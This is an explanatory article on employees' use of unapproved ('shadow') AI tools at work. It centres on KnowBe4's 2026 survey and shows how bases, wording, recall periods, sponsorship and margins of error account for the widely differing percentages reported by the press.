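# Unapproved AI tools at work: the 2026 KnowBe4 report and the evidence around it

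## What counts as an unapproved AI tool

On 3 July 2026 the technology news site TechRadar ran the headline *More than half of employees are using unapproved AI tools at work*. The figure was 55% of UK employees, and it came from KnowBe4, which sells security training to employers.

Shadow AI is the common name for people doing their jobs with AI tools that their employer has neither provided nor authorised. The tool is often a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which anyone can open in a browser, and the work is mostly ordinary. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists drafting and summarising documents, reviewing code, analysing data and preparing presentations.

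The term "shadow AI" comes from "shadow IT", which covers any software or equipment that staff adopt without the IT department. *Shadow IT* (2023), by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's advisory body on computer security, defines it as unknown assets that people in an organisation use for business purposes. Company files in an employee's personal cloud storage count. A personal phone under a proper "bring your own device" scheme does not, even though the employee owns it, because the employer keeps some control over the data on it. The NCSC adds that staff rarely act out of malice and are usually working around official tools that handle a task badly. In September 2026 the agency addressed AI, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports its definition of shadow AI as AI technology outside an organisation's approved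 systems and processes, a form of shadow IT.

A technology can also stop counting as unapproved. The New Zealand Government's *Why people use shadow cloud* gives personal mobile phones at work as an example of shadow IT that has since become accepted practice.

The term "shadow AI" suggests secrecy, but definitions differ on whether secrecy is required. *Shadow AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes use without the employer's "knowledge, approval, or oversight". A survey by the news site Cybernews, reported in the Journal of Accountancy, counted any tool the company had not formally approved. Use can be unapproved without being secret, as when a boss watches someone use a chatbot that nobody has approved. Employees can also hide their use of a chatbot the company pays for. TechRadar interpreted KnowBe4's report as covering all unapproved AI, whether or not the employer notices it, so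 the 55% is not a count of people hiding their AI use.

### Four situations behind one word

An employee who pastes a draft contract into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, may or may not be doing something wrong, depending on where she works.

Her employer may have banned it, in which case she is breaking a rule by using it. TechFinitive, a technology site, recalled that Apple, Amazon, Samsung and JP Morgan Chase had banned or severely restricted ChatGPT because they feared staff would give confidential data to its maker, OpenAI.

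An employee might also use Claude at a company that pays for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and has never mentioned Claude. Many people seem to be in this position. According to TechRadar, 27% in the KnowBe4 survey occasionally find their own tools on top of the ones they are given. A survey by the software company Software AG, described by TechFinitive, found that half of respondents used "non-company issued" tools. That category includes both employees who defy a ban and those who simply prefer a different chatbot.

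A worker's AI tool may also be unapproved because her company has no AI policy. CMS notes that shadow AI often occurs where there is no such policy. TechRadar's *Many workers are using AI in the office without approval* reports a 2023 survey by the software company Salesforce, which put the share of companies with no policy at 37% and the share with a clearly defined one at 21%. In companies without a policy, the term "unapproved" is accurate but not very informative, since there may have been no approval to seek. Having no policy is also different from providing no tool, because a company can forbid every chatbot in writing and provide none.

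Finally, her manager may know and not mind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that both chambers of the US Congress have cleared Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and that the House has also cleared Claude. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, is not on the newspaper's list, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna described staff using "ChatGPT, Claude, Grok" and said she liked Grok better herself. An aide who used Grok in such an office would have her boss's approval but not the institution's, and could honestly tell a survey that the tool was approved or that it wasn't. Žilvinas Girėnas of the AI company nexos.ai, whom the Journal of Accountancy quoted, thinks the habit spreads when managers "turn a blind eye" and no clear policy exists, because employees then assume that anything goes.

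All four fit the plain meaning of an unapproved tool, which is an AI product that someone uses for work but the employer has not provided or authorised, whether or not it is banned. Headlines switch between the four without explanation. On 15 June 2026 TechRadar published Hale (2026), *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*, with "unapproved" in the summary. Three days later it published Udinmwen (2026), *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, on a survey by the software company PagerDuty. An alternative headline for that article refers to two-thirds of office workers using "banned" tools. The choice of word affects the survey result. When Salesforce asked about both in 2023, 55% of people who used generative AI at work had used unapproved tools and 40% had used banned ones.

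Respondents also often do not know the rules. SecurityInfoWatch's *KnowBe4 research uncovers disconnect between workplace AI adoption and policy awareness* (2025) reported an earlier KnowBe4 survey, across six countries, in which 60.2% of employees used AI at work but only 18.5% were aware of their company's policy on it. Even if every employee who knew of a policy also used AI, more than two-thirds of AI users did not know of one. Many of those users must be guessing when they say whether their tool is approved.

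### Accounts and uses

The same chatbot can be available through a consumer account or an enterprise account. A consumer account is a personal login, free or paid, on terms the employer did not negotiate. An enterprise account is a login under the employer's contract, usually with limits on how the provider keeps and uses data, and with records for the company's administrators.

Suppose an analyst pastes a customer list into ChatGPT and asks for a summary. If she is logged in to her personal account, OpenAI may use the conversation to train later models unless she has switched that off. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, this default applies to the paid Plus and Pro plans as well as the Free plan, so paying for her own subscription does not get her business terms. Switching it off covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.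 If she then clicks thumbs up on an answer, the whole conversation may still be used for training. The chat stays in her own history, and she, not her employer, decides whether to export or delete it.

If she logs in through her company's ChatGPT Enterprise account, she can type the same words and get much the same summary. OpenAI does not train on them by default. On its page about enterprise privacy, OpenAI also promises the company control over how long it keeps the data, who has access, and which internal sources ChatGPT can draw on. She can sign in through the employer's own login system, and a request to export the data goes to whoever runs the workspace. (Company plans are not all alike. OpenAI lists control over retention for Enterprise but not for its Business plan.)

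So an IT department that approves "ChatGPT" has usually approved only one kind of login to it. BlackFog (2026), a company that sells software to stop data theft, surveyed 2,000 people and found that 34% used free versions of AI tools their company had approved. These people can truthfully say their tool is approved, even if they have put a customer list into a consumer account.

Approval can also apply to particular data and tasks. In March 2026 the office that runs the US Senate's computers approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for use "with Senate data", according to the notice published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. For Copilot, the notice lists routine work such as drafting, summarising and research. Each employee gets one free licence, to either Gemini Chat or ChatGPT Enterprise (404 Media, 2026). A Senate aide who opened a personal ChatGPT account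 would be using an approved brand without a Senate licence.

Some arrangements fall between approved and unapproved use. Microsoft lets people who pay for Copilot at home use it on work documents. According to Microsoft, access to the file stays tied to the work account, and the company's data protection still applies. An administrator can block this use for some or all staff. If it is allowed, Microsoft's guidance for administrators confirms that employees need no Copilot licence from the organisation. Whether this is shadow AI therefore depends on a setting the employee may never have seen. AI features inside software the company already runs are also hard to classify, and *From Frontier to Shadow AI* counts them among the ways shadow AI enters a workplace. An update can add an AI button to a program that the IT department approved years earlier.

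### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot produces text, images or code, and a person decides what to do with them. An AI agent carries out steps by itself in connected software, such as email or file storage. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a typical agent as a language model connected to outside tools, data sources, a memory and a means of planning. A person sets the goal and permissions, and the agent then works without continuous human intervention.

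An employee who pastes an email into a chatbot discloses only that email, but one who connects an agent to her work inbox gives it ongoing access to everything there, and possibly the power to send replies in her name. A sensible employer would therefore have to specify what an agent may read and do when approving it. Many products now work both ways, and a survey question about "AI tools" doesn't distinguish between these uses.

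### How to read a survey percentage

Most figures on shadow AI come from surveys. Before comparing two figures, it helps to know who was asked, which group the percentage refers to (the base), what period the question covered (the recall period), how the question was worded, and who paid for the survey.

In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 545 use AI for work. Of those, 300 have at some point used a tool the company had not approved, including 150 who did so in the past week. The employees' behaviour is the same in every row of this table.

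| Question | Answering yes | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you used an unapproved AI tool in the past week? | 150 | 1,000 employees | 15% |
| Have you ever used one at work? | 300 | 1,000 employees | 30% |
| Have you ever used one at work? | 300 | 545 AI users | 55% |

The figure also depends on who is polled and which tools the question covers. If 400 of the 1,000 employees work in a warehouse and never use AI, a poll of only the 600 office staff will produce a figure of 50%. If only 60 people have used a tool the company expressly bans, a question about banned tools will produce a figure of 6% of the workforce.

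Real surveys are also misreported in this way, usually by people other than the pollster. For Salesforce's *More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work*, the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 full-time employees in 14 countries in October 2023. It found that 28% used generative AI at work. Of those users, 55% had used unapproved tools, which is about 15% of everyone surveyed. TechRadar reported the figure as 55% of "all workers", more than three times the share the survey found.

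The same thing seems to have happened in 2026. According to SecurityBrief US, BlackFog's survey found that 49% of respondents used unapproved tools, and that 58% of those users relied on free versions. Those free-version users make up about 28% of the sample. TechRadar's *Is 'Shadow AI' a threat to your business?* gives 58% as the share of employees using unapproved or free tools in place of the company's own. This looks like the same figure, applied to all employees instead of only those who used unapproved tools.

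Recall periods can also distort the figures, though less obviously. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* uses an October 2025 survey of 2,003 UK employees by the research firm Censuswide. In it, 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% did so every week. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back counts towards the 71% and will count in every later "ever used" figure, so these figures tend to rise even when habits don't change. The 71% is the figure that others repeated, including CMS and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC in its September warning.

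Microsoft sells workplace AI, and the announcement quotes its UK chief executive, Darren Hardman, saying that "only enterprise-grade AI delivers the functionality that employees want". KnowBe4 and BlackFog also sell remedies for the problem they measure. That does not make their numbers false, and Microsoft did publish the 51% next to the 71%. But a sponsor chooses the questions and the headline figure, and a company selling a remedy has little reason to choose the smaller one.

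## The KnowBe4 report: what was asked and what was found

KnowBe4 published the worldwide results of the survey behind the 55% on 20 May 2026 in *From Agentic Risk to Human Wins* (2026), which is mostly about how companies get staff to behave securely and covers unapproved AI tools in only a few pages. National results followed at the end of June. The British press release, *Over Half of British Employees Are Currently Using 'Unapproved' AI Tools* (2026), came out on 30 June, and TechRadar's article appeared three days later.

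The worldwide report has no separate figures for Britain. It does contain a 55% figure, but that is the share of employees across all countries who agreed that time pressure or distractions can lead them into a security mistake even when they know the safe thing to do. KnowBe4 also made short datasheets for individual countries, most of them under the same title. The datasheet for Britain, KnowBe4's *From Agentic Risk to Human Wins Report*, gives a national figure of 21% for employees who go outside the official tools.

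### Who answered, and who paid

The market research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,200 employees and 800 security decision-makers at organisations with at least 250 staff. According to KnowBe4's Japanese datasheet, *エージェンティックAIのリスクを「人間の強み」へ*, they came from 13 countries or regions, the decision-makers were executives and managers in IT or security, and the employees had no security duties. Of these, 1,400 employees and 330 decision-makers came from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which KnowBe4 treats as one region.

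The employees worked in a wide range of industries, including healthcare and pharmaceuticals (300), manufacturing (291) and the public sector (269). Only 139 worked in information technology, so the high rate of AI use (82% of employees) isn't the result of surveying mostly programmers. The survey left out small firms, so "UK employees" in the headlines means employees of fairly large organisations. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the result. A company with 30 staff is less likely to have anyone whose job is to approve software, but it is also less likely to have bought everyone an AI tool.

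KnowBe4, which sells security training and software for controlling AI agents, paid for the survey. In its May press release, KnowBe4 (2026) lists shadow AI among the threats its platform combats and counts more than 70,000 organisations as customers. According to the company's announcement of Agent Risk Manager, one of its products, the software makes an inventory of a company's AI agents and tries to stop them from sharing sensitive information. KnowBe4 therefore has a commercial interest in the report's conclusion that companies should manage the risks from people and from AI agents together.

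### The British figures

Besides the 55%, TechRadar gives one other finding about British employees: "as many as one in 10" knowingly share sensitive company information with unapproved tools. It is unclear whether this means one in ten of all employees, which would be 100 people in a company of 1,000, or one in ten of the 55%, which would be 55. KnowBe4's Dutch datasheet, *Van Agentic Risk naar Human Wins*, reports that 81% of Dutch employees know that AI tools may store or use what they type in ways that expose sensitive company information. So Vanson Bourne did ask about data, at least in the Netherlands.

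The other British figures come from the decision-makers. Only 16% told Vanson Bourne that their organisation is effective at managing the safe use of AI, and 46% have set targets for making AI agents safer over the next 12 months. In the summary of its press release, KnowBe4 adds that 85% see a need for improvement in keeping AI tools and agents within security policy. The 85% and the 16% add up to 101%, which rounding can produce, so they may together account for all the answers to a single question, though this is a guess. If so, the 16% are the decision-makers who see nothing to improve, and many of the 85% may think their organisation is doing reasonably well.

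In 19% of the British organisations, AI agents act on their own across several workflows with limited human oversight, compared with 17% worldwide. Fewer British organisations have autonomous agents at all, 48% against 58% worldwide, according to KnowBe4. Assuming the 19% is part of the 48%, as the 17% is part of the 58% in the worldwide report, about two in five British organisations with autonomous agents supervise them only loosely, against three in ten worldwide. This may be the most worrying of the British findings, but TechRadar covered it in one clause.

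### Looking for the 55%

KnowBe4 published one question about where employees get their AI tools. Only the 2,637 employees who use AI at work answered it, choosing which of four statements best described how they use AI in their day-to-day work. The table gives their answers and also shows them as shares of all 3,200 employees.

| Answer | Share of AI users | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
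| Only tools my organisation provides | 59% | 49% |
| Mostly those, but occasionally tools I find myself | 27% | 22% |
| Mainly tools I find myself | 10% | 8% |
| Not sure which tools are official | 4% | 3% |
| (Does not use AI at work) | – | 18% |

Thirty-seven percent of AI users, or about 30% of all employees, find at least some of their AI tools themselves. Even if everyone who was unsure were using an unapproved tool, the total would be only 41% of AI users.

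A tool that someone finds on their own isn't necessarily unapproved, either. Someone may find a transcription service, ask the IT department about it and get permission. The opposite error is also possible, since a person who uses her employer's chosen chatbot through a consumer account could honestly tick the first answer. The question is still a good one because people can say what they do without knowing their company's policy.

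KnowBe4's own datasheet puts Britain well below the global average, with 21% of UK employees saying they "don't always use official corporate AI tools". Anyone who uses an unapproved AI tool is not always using the official ones, so if 55% use unapproved tools, at least 55% should say they don't always use official ones.

The 21% and 55% figures could both be right if they had different bases, but this seems unlikely. If the 21% is a share of all employees, the 55% is a share of AI users, and both describe the same people, then only 38% of British employees use AI at work, because 55% of 38% is 21%. Worldwide, 82% of employees in the survey use it, and nothing else KnowBe4 published suggests that Britain is so far behind.

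A difference in recall period would better explain the two figures. The 55% could be an "ever used" figure, while the 21% describes people's usual habits. This is the most charitable explanation, but it would make the word "Currently" in KnowBe4's headline wrong.

The question behind the 55% may also have covered more than AI. When KnowBe4 asked security managers about unapproved technology, it grouped software, apps and AI tools in a single answer. If it asked employees a similar question, the 55% would include anyone who installed a free PDF converter, and the press office would have narrowed "tools" to "AI tools".

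None of this can be settled without the wording of the question and the number of people who answered it. KnowBe4 gives neither in the worldwide report or the British datasheet. The 30 June press release may have included both, but TechRadar did not report them.

The other 55% is the worldwide figure for mistakes under time pressure. There is no evidence that somebody copied it by mistake. Britain's figure for mistakes under pressure is 47%, so a mix-up would have required presenting a worldwide number for one question as a British number for another.

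A share of 55% would be plausible for Britain. Microsoft's survey found 51% using unapproved consumer tools every week, although Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten had used a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of. But a similar result in another company's survey doesn't show what KnowBe4 asked. There is a published statement of what the 21% measures, but only a headline for the 55%. The worldwide figure of 37% of AI users is a better one to take from this survey, because it comes with its question, answer options and base.

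TechRadar's 27% for people who occasionally find their own tools seems to be a worldwide number too. It matches the worldwide result, and it can't describe the same group as the British 21% who don't always use the official tools, because that 21% would include everyone who occasionally finds their own.

### The same survey in other countries

KnowBe4's publicity describes the employees' behaviour differently in almost every country. For example, *Singapore workers fear deepfake scams & weak AI oversight* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 32% in Singapore "commonly source their own agentic AI tools" when approved ones are unavailable or too restrictive. The table lists the national figures. Its last column gives the figure for decision-makers who named unapproved software, apps or AI tools as a behaviour that had affected their security.

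| Place | What KnowBe4 reports about employees | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 21% don't always use official AI tools | 58% |
| Netherlands | 27% use their own if approved tools are missing or too restrictive | 50% |
| Japan | 28% use AI tools other than official ones | 44% |
| Singapore | 32% commonly find their own if approved tools are unavailable or too restrictive | 56% |
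| Germany | 37% will look for their own if official tools are restricted or too slow | 42% |
| South Africa | 37% will look for their own if official tools are restricted or too slow | 48% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 59% use unapproved tools outside policy (Australian workers) | 59% |

With 21%, Britain comes last in the table. With 55%, it would come second.

The wording began to change in the worldwide report, where KnowBe4 writes that over a third of employees "commonly source their own agentic AI tools where official options are unavailable or restrictive". No question in the report matches this. The closest one covered where people get their tools, and most of the 37% there chose the answer with the word "occasionally". It included any AI tool, so a person who sometimes asks a free chatbot to fix a paragraph would count, and it didn't cover why people look elsewhere. Vanson Bourne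 may have asked a second question that KnowBe4 left out. One sign of this is that KnowBe4 gives the worldwide share as 34% in the Japanese datasheet, which matches neither the 37% of AI users nor the 30% of all employees.

For South Africa, KnowBe4 describes an intention rather than a habit, writing that 37% of workers there "will actively source their own unapproved agentic AI tools to bypass administrative blocks". Its German datasheet has nearly the same sentence in translation, with the same 37%. The match could be a coincidence, but 37% is also the worldwide figure for AI users, so KnowBe4 may have used a template and carried the number from one datasheet to the next.

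KnowBe4's datasheet for Australia and New Zealand gives 59% as both the share of decision-makers who say unsanctioned software and AI applications have harmed their security and the share of Australian workers who "admit to using unapproved tools outside policy". It also says that 57% of workers intentionally use workarounds to get past security controls "for productivity purposes". The wording of both claims about workers closely follows answer options in the worldwide report. One option is "Use of unapproved software, apps or AI tools outside policy", and another is about intentional workarounds to bypass security controls for productivity. But those options belong to a question that KnowBe4 put to the decision-makers.

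It looks very much as if someone rewrote what managers think of their staff as what the staff admit. The worldwide report shows no sign of a parallel question for employees, though there could have been one with the same options and, by coincidence, the same 59% result. The trade press article *AI use outpaces governance in Australia & New Zealand* (Tarre, 2026) then gave the number a third meaning, reporting that 59% of employees "commonly source their own agentic AI tools".

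The same swap can't explain the British 55%, because the matching figure for British decision-makers is 58%. Still, KnowBe4 seems to have confused the two groups' answers in one country's datasheet, which is a reason to be less trusting of its press release for another country.

### What the security managers said

The British figure of 58% comes from a question that asked decision-makers which types of human behaviour had the greatest impact on their organisation's security in the past 12 months. Although the question said "greatest", respondents could choose several answers. The worldwide answers add up to 291%, so the average respondent chose almost three of the six behaviours on offer. Everyday mistakes came top worldwide with 58%, which matches the British figure by coincidence. Unapproved software, apps and AI tools got 51%, as did poor awareness of the rules, followed by employees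 who fell for scams (49%), deliberate workarounds (47%) and malicious insiders (35%).

The 58% of British managers who chose unapproved tools may each have considered something else more important. The answer also covers far more than AI, and a manager whose only trouble was a personal Dropbox account would tick it. TechRadar reported this as the share of decision-makers "identifying shadow AI as the biggest risk". In the British datasheet, KnowBe4 says that unsanctioned software and "rogue AI applications" have "directly degraded or actively compromised" these organisations' security, but it didn't ask managers whether the impact was a breach, a near miss or a week of extra work for the IT department. KnowBe4 describes the result accurately in its Japanese datasheet, where it says that 44% of Japanese security managers named unapproved software and shadow AI as a human problem with the greatest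 impact on their security in the past 12 months.

The 55% and 58% figures are unrelated, so their closeness is not a sign, as TechRadar took it to be, that decision-makers are well aware of what their employees do. If two people in a company of 5,000 paste customer records into a chatbot and one of them causes an incident, the security manager may well name unapproved tools as a problem, even though the other 4,998 employees have never used one. This is also why 58% of British managers can name the problem while only 21% of British employees use tools other than the official ones.

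KnowBe4 wrote in its worldwide press release that "a staggering 52%" of organisations report that their use of AI is "unapproved or ungoverned". This figure, also much repeated, comes from a question with six possible answers.

| How the organisation uses AI | Decision-makers |
|---|---|
| With formal approval and governance | 48% |
| With formal approval, but limited or unclear governance | 37% |
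| Without official approval in at least some areas | 11% |
| Without official approval in a few areas | 3% |
| In ways the respondent isn't sure about | 1% |
| Not at all | 1% |

KnowBe4's 52% includes everyone outside the top row. Most of them, 37 of the 52 points, have approved AI and think their governance could be better, so calling their AI use "ungoverned" is an exaggeration. Only 14% report use without official approval, and even they may mean only one department. A headline saying that one organisation in seven knows of unapproved AI use would have been correct, and might have raised the more interesting question of why the figure is so low. In the same survey, 30% of employees find their own tools, so most large organisations should have some who do. Either the managers don't know about them or they don't regard a self-sourced tool as unapproved.

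The British equivalent of the 52% is 51%. KnowBe4's British datasheet describes this group as leaders who admit that AI use in their organisation "is entirely unapproved or lacks formal corporate governance". None of the six answer options resembles "entirely unapproved", and KnowBe4 gives no breakdown for Britain. If British managers answered like everyone else, most of the 51% have formally approved AI.

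In Singapore the equivalent figure is 44% of organisations. Tarre reports that KnowBe4's adviser Kawin Boonyapredee, commenting on this figure, warned against leaving "nearly half of your corporate AI usage ungoverned". He treated a share of organisations as a share of the AI use inside each one. The British datasheet may contain a similar mistake. It attributes up to 41% of all security incidents to everyday slips, but no published question asked anyone to count incidents. The 41% is probably the share of managers who said everyday mistakes had a great impact, which would be a much weaker finding.

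### How precise the percentages are

A survey of a few hundred people can miss the true figure by chance alone. For a simple random sample, the usual measure of this is the 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of people who gave the answer, as a decimal, and n is the number of people asked. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. The formula uses 1.96 because about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure.

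Singapore is a useful example of the survey's margin of error because its sample size is public. Vanson Bourne asked 200 employees there, and 32% said they find their own tools. The 95% margin of error is 6.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 25% to 39%. Of the 50 decision-makers in Singapore, 56% said unsanctioned software and AI apps had affected their security. The range for this smaller group is much wider, from 42% to 70%.

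Britain's result of 55% supports the phrase "more than half" only if the margin of error is smaller than 5 points, which requires at least 381 respondents. If Britain's sample was the same size as Japan's, 300 employees, the range would be 49% to 61%, and "about half" would have been the safer headline. The British sample may well have been larger, since its region supplied 1,400 employees, but that total also covered Germany, the Netherlands and South Africa.

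Sampling error can't explain the gap between 55% and 21%, even if the British sample was small. KnowBe4 presents both figures as results of this survey. If they are, the same British employees gave both answers, and a sample that was unrepresentative by chance would have affected both.

The formula also works only if every employee had an equal chance of being asked. Companies such as Vanson Bourne commonly recruit from online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires, often for a small reward. KnowBe4 doesn't explain in its description of the method how Vanson Bourne found these respondents. If it used panels, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because people who fill in online forms in their spare time may be more comfortable with software than their colleagues and quicker to try a new chatbot. Suppose that 30% of all employees use unapproved tools but 40%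 of panel members do. A survey of 10,000 panel members would then give a figure of 40% with a margin of error of one point, but that figure would be ten points too high, and surveying more panel members wouldn't correct it.

KnowBe4 also seems not to have weighted the worldwide figures by the size of each country's workforce, as pollsters usually do. Singapore supplied 200 employees and Japan 300, although Japan has more than ten times as many workers. In the Asia-Pacific region, 29% of employees strongly agreed that they feel safe reporting a security mistake. The national figures were 21% in Japan, 27% in Singapore and 43% in Australia and New Zealand. If Australia and New Zealand supplied the region's remaining 200 employees, pooling everyone's answers without weighting gives exactly 29%. Weighting by workforce size would lower the result towards Japan's. The 30% of employees who find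 their own AI tools is therefore an average over the people Vanson Bourne polled, and a different mix of countries would have changed it.

The formula also assumes that every answer is true. Employees who hide their chatbot use from their managers may not mention it to a pollster either, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

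## Other surveys of employees, and why their figures differ

More than a dozen surveys since the start of 2025, including KnowBe4's, have estimated unapproved AI use at work. The highest figure, 81% of employees, is from UpGuard's *The State of Shadow AI*. The lowest from a large survey is 27%, from the password-manager company 1Password, according to Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*. Both surveys date from 2025, so growth over time can't explain the threefold difference.

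Most of the sponsors sell products or services that an employer worried about these risks might buy. UpGuard makes software that monitors security risks, and its web page ends with an offer of a free product tour. WatchGuard, which published *Employees Drive Rising Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), supplies security products to IT contractors, and its director of security operations calls the findings "an opportunity" for those contractors. *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* comes from TrustedTech, a Microsoft reseller that also offers to assess whether a company is ready for Copilot. BlackFog, which announced its findings in *Shadow AI Threat Grows Inside Enterprises*, sells a product for detecting shadow AI. PagerDuty, which published *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), sells software for running IT operations.

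A few sponsors are further from the security industry. SThree, whose survey appears in IT Brief UK's *Half of UK tech staff turning to risky 'shadow AI'* (2025), is a consultancy that supplies technical staff. Ricoh sells workplace technology, the subject of its *Businesses face added productivity, governance and security challenges with disconnected workplace technology* (2026). Cybernews is a news site, but a release promoting its figures, Pressat's *The AI approval paradox*, quotes the head of product at nexos.ai, which sells an AI platform to companies.

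| Sponsor and date | People asked | Tools counted | Period | Result and base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard, July–August 2025 | 1,020 employees, US and UK | Unapproved | None given | 81% of employees |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | 2,003 employees, UK | Unapproved consumer tools | Ever; weekly | 71%; 51% of employees |
| PagerDuty, April 2026 | 1,250 office staff outside IT, large companies, four countries | Tools they believed company policy did not allow | Ever | 66% of AI users |
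| WatchGuard, April 2026 | 684 employees, firms with 50 to 500 staff, eight countries | Unauthorised | None given | 64% of employees |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed adults, US | Not approved by the employer | None given | 59% of employees |
| SThree, published December 2025 | UK tech workers, within a survey of over 5,000 people in six countries | Unapproved | Weekly | 50% of UK tech workers |
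| BlackFog, November 2025 | 2,000 employees, companies with over 500 staff, UK and US | Not sanctioned by the employer | None given | 49% of employees |
| TrustedTech, March 2026 | 2,001 employees, UK and US | Unapproved | None given | 48% of employees |
| Ricoh, published October 2026 | Workers | Non-approved, used to get work done quickly | Monthly | 45% of workers |
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 knowledge workers | Unapproved | None given | 27% of knowledge workers |

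The Ricoh figure comes from Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026). Hale (2026) reports in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. That figure may be the 45% rounded up, or a broader count that includes people who use them for reasons other than speed.

The TrustedTech and BlackFog surveys are the most alike in design. Each questioned about 2,000 people, half of them British and half American, and counted use of tools the employer hadn't approved, without specifying a time period. Different polling firms ran them, Censuswide for TrustedTech and Sapio Research for BlackFog, but the results were close, at 48% and 49%. So the surveys aren't just noise, and similar designs can produce similar figures, though two surveys can also agree because they share the same faults.

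### Wording

Cybernews's follow-up questions show how much its survey figure depends on the meaning of "unapproved". According to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 59% of US employees used AI tools their company hadn't formally approved, but only 10% said their company strictly prohibited such use. Even if everyone in that 10% used unapproved tools, the other 49 points would come from employees who reported no strict ban. Another 23% of employees said there was no official policy, 16% didn't know whether there was one, and 16% said their company actively encouraged the use of unapproved tools.

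Of the employees who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager knew and supported it. The other 43% of that group, who used the tools without a manager's support, make up about 25% of all employees, since 59% of employees used unapproved tools. The same survey could have supported a headline of 59%, 25% or "at most 10%", depending on whether "unapproved" means unlisted, unsupported or forbidden. MarketingProfs reported the 57% right after the 59% without saying that it covered only employees who used unapproved tools, so a reader could subtract one from the other and conclude that only 2% of employees lack their manager's support.

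A small British survey used a narrower definition from the start. The European's *Unclear AI rules risk driving talent away from UK employers, survey suggests* reports that the company Red Eagle Tech asked 200 full-time workers about using consumer AI tools for work without their employer's knowledge, and 32% said they had. The margin of error is more than six points, but the figure is still much closer to the 25% than to the 59%, as expected if secrecy accounts for the difference.

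Some survey questions don't mention approval. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) reports a survey of 1,020 employees by the career site Resume Now, in which 76% used "personally sourced" AI tools for work and 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Many of the 52% had little choice but to find their own tools, and their employers may not have forbidden it. The figure from KnowBe4's similar question was only 37% of AI users, but they all worked for larger organisations.

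IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers use AI in their jobs, but only 22% rely exclusively on tools from their employer. If both percentages describe all office workers, then 58% use a tool their employer didn't provide, though some of them may have permission. Subtracting 22% from 100% would give 78%, which is too high because it includes the 20% who don't use AI at all.

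In PagerDuty's survey, 66% of AI users said they had used tools that they believed their company's policies did not allow. This wording should have produced one of the lowest figures, because anyone who assumed the tools were allowed, or had never thought about it, would answer no. TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* says these people "knew they weren't permitted", which is a stronger claim than that they believed it. Many employees don't know their company's policy, so some of these respondents may have used tools that no policy prohibited.

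### Recall period

The best evidence on recall periods comes from surveys that asked the same people about more than one period, as Microsoft's did. In SThree's survey, half of UK tech workers used unapproved tools weekly and 23% used them daily. UpGuard's figure falls from 81% to about half for regular use, according to CIO Dive, and to 40% for daily use.

Censuswide ran both Microsoft's survey and TrustedTech's, five months apart. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK senior leaders more likely to use Shadow AI tools*, reports the British half of TrustedTech's results separately, with 47% of employees using unapproved AI tools. In Microsoft's survey, 71% had ever used them. The country and polling firm are the same, so much of the gap probably comes from the difference between "have used" and "use". Workplace Insight's *Most people now use unapproved AI tools despite security and privacy risks* describes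 Microsoft's 71% as people who have "used or tried" such tools.

Microsoft's weekly figure fits less well. The total should include everyone who uses the tools weekly, so 51% weekly is hard to reconcile with 47% in total. Chance could explain most of a four-point difference between samples of this size. Microsoft's wording could also explain it. Microsoft writes that 71% have used the tools "and 51% continue to do so every week", which reads most naturally as 51% of all employees but could mean 51% of the 71%. In that case, weekly users would be 36% of employees, and the two surveys would agree quite well.

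Six figures in the table are hard to interpret because they have no stated period. Someone who used an unapproved tool twice last spring may or may not consider herself a person who "uses" it.

### Working through a base error

TechRadar reported that 55% of workers in Salesforce's 2023 survey used unapproved AI tools, but that was the share among AI users. The share among all workers was about 15%. PagerDuty made the same kind of mistake in the title of its own survey, where it claimed that 66% of office professionals have used AI at work despite company policy. In the text, PagerDuty gives the 66% as a share of "those who have ever used AI as part of their work responsibilities". TechRadar followed the title and reported "two in three office professionals".

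How much difference does this make? PagerDuty doesn't give the share of its sample who have ever used AI for work, but the report contains a clue. According to PagerDuty, 88% of all respondents have shared work-related information with public AI tools. Presumably those people have used AI for work, so AI users are at least 88% of the sample. The share of all office professionals who have used a forbidden tool is then at least

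0.66 × 0.88 = 0.58

and at most 66%, if everyone in the sample uses AI. The error adds no more than eight points. In Salesforce's survey, where only 28% of workers used generative AI, the same error added 40 points. As AI use approaches 100% of a sample, the two bases become the same people and the mistake stops mattering.

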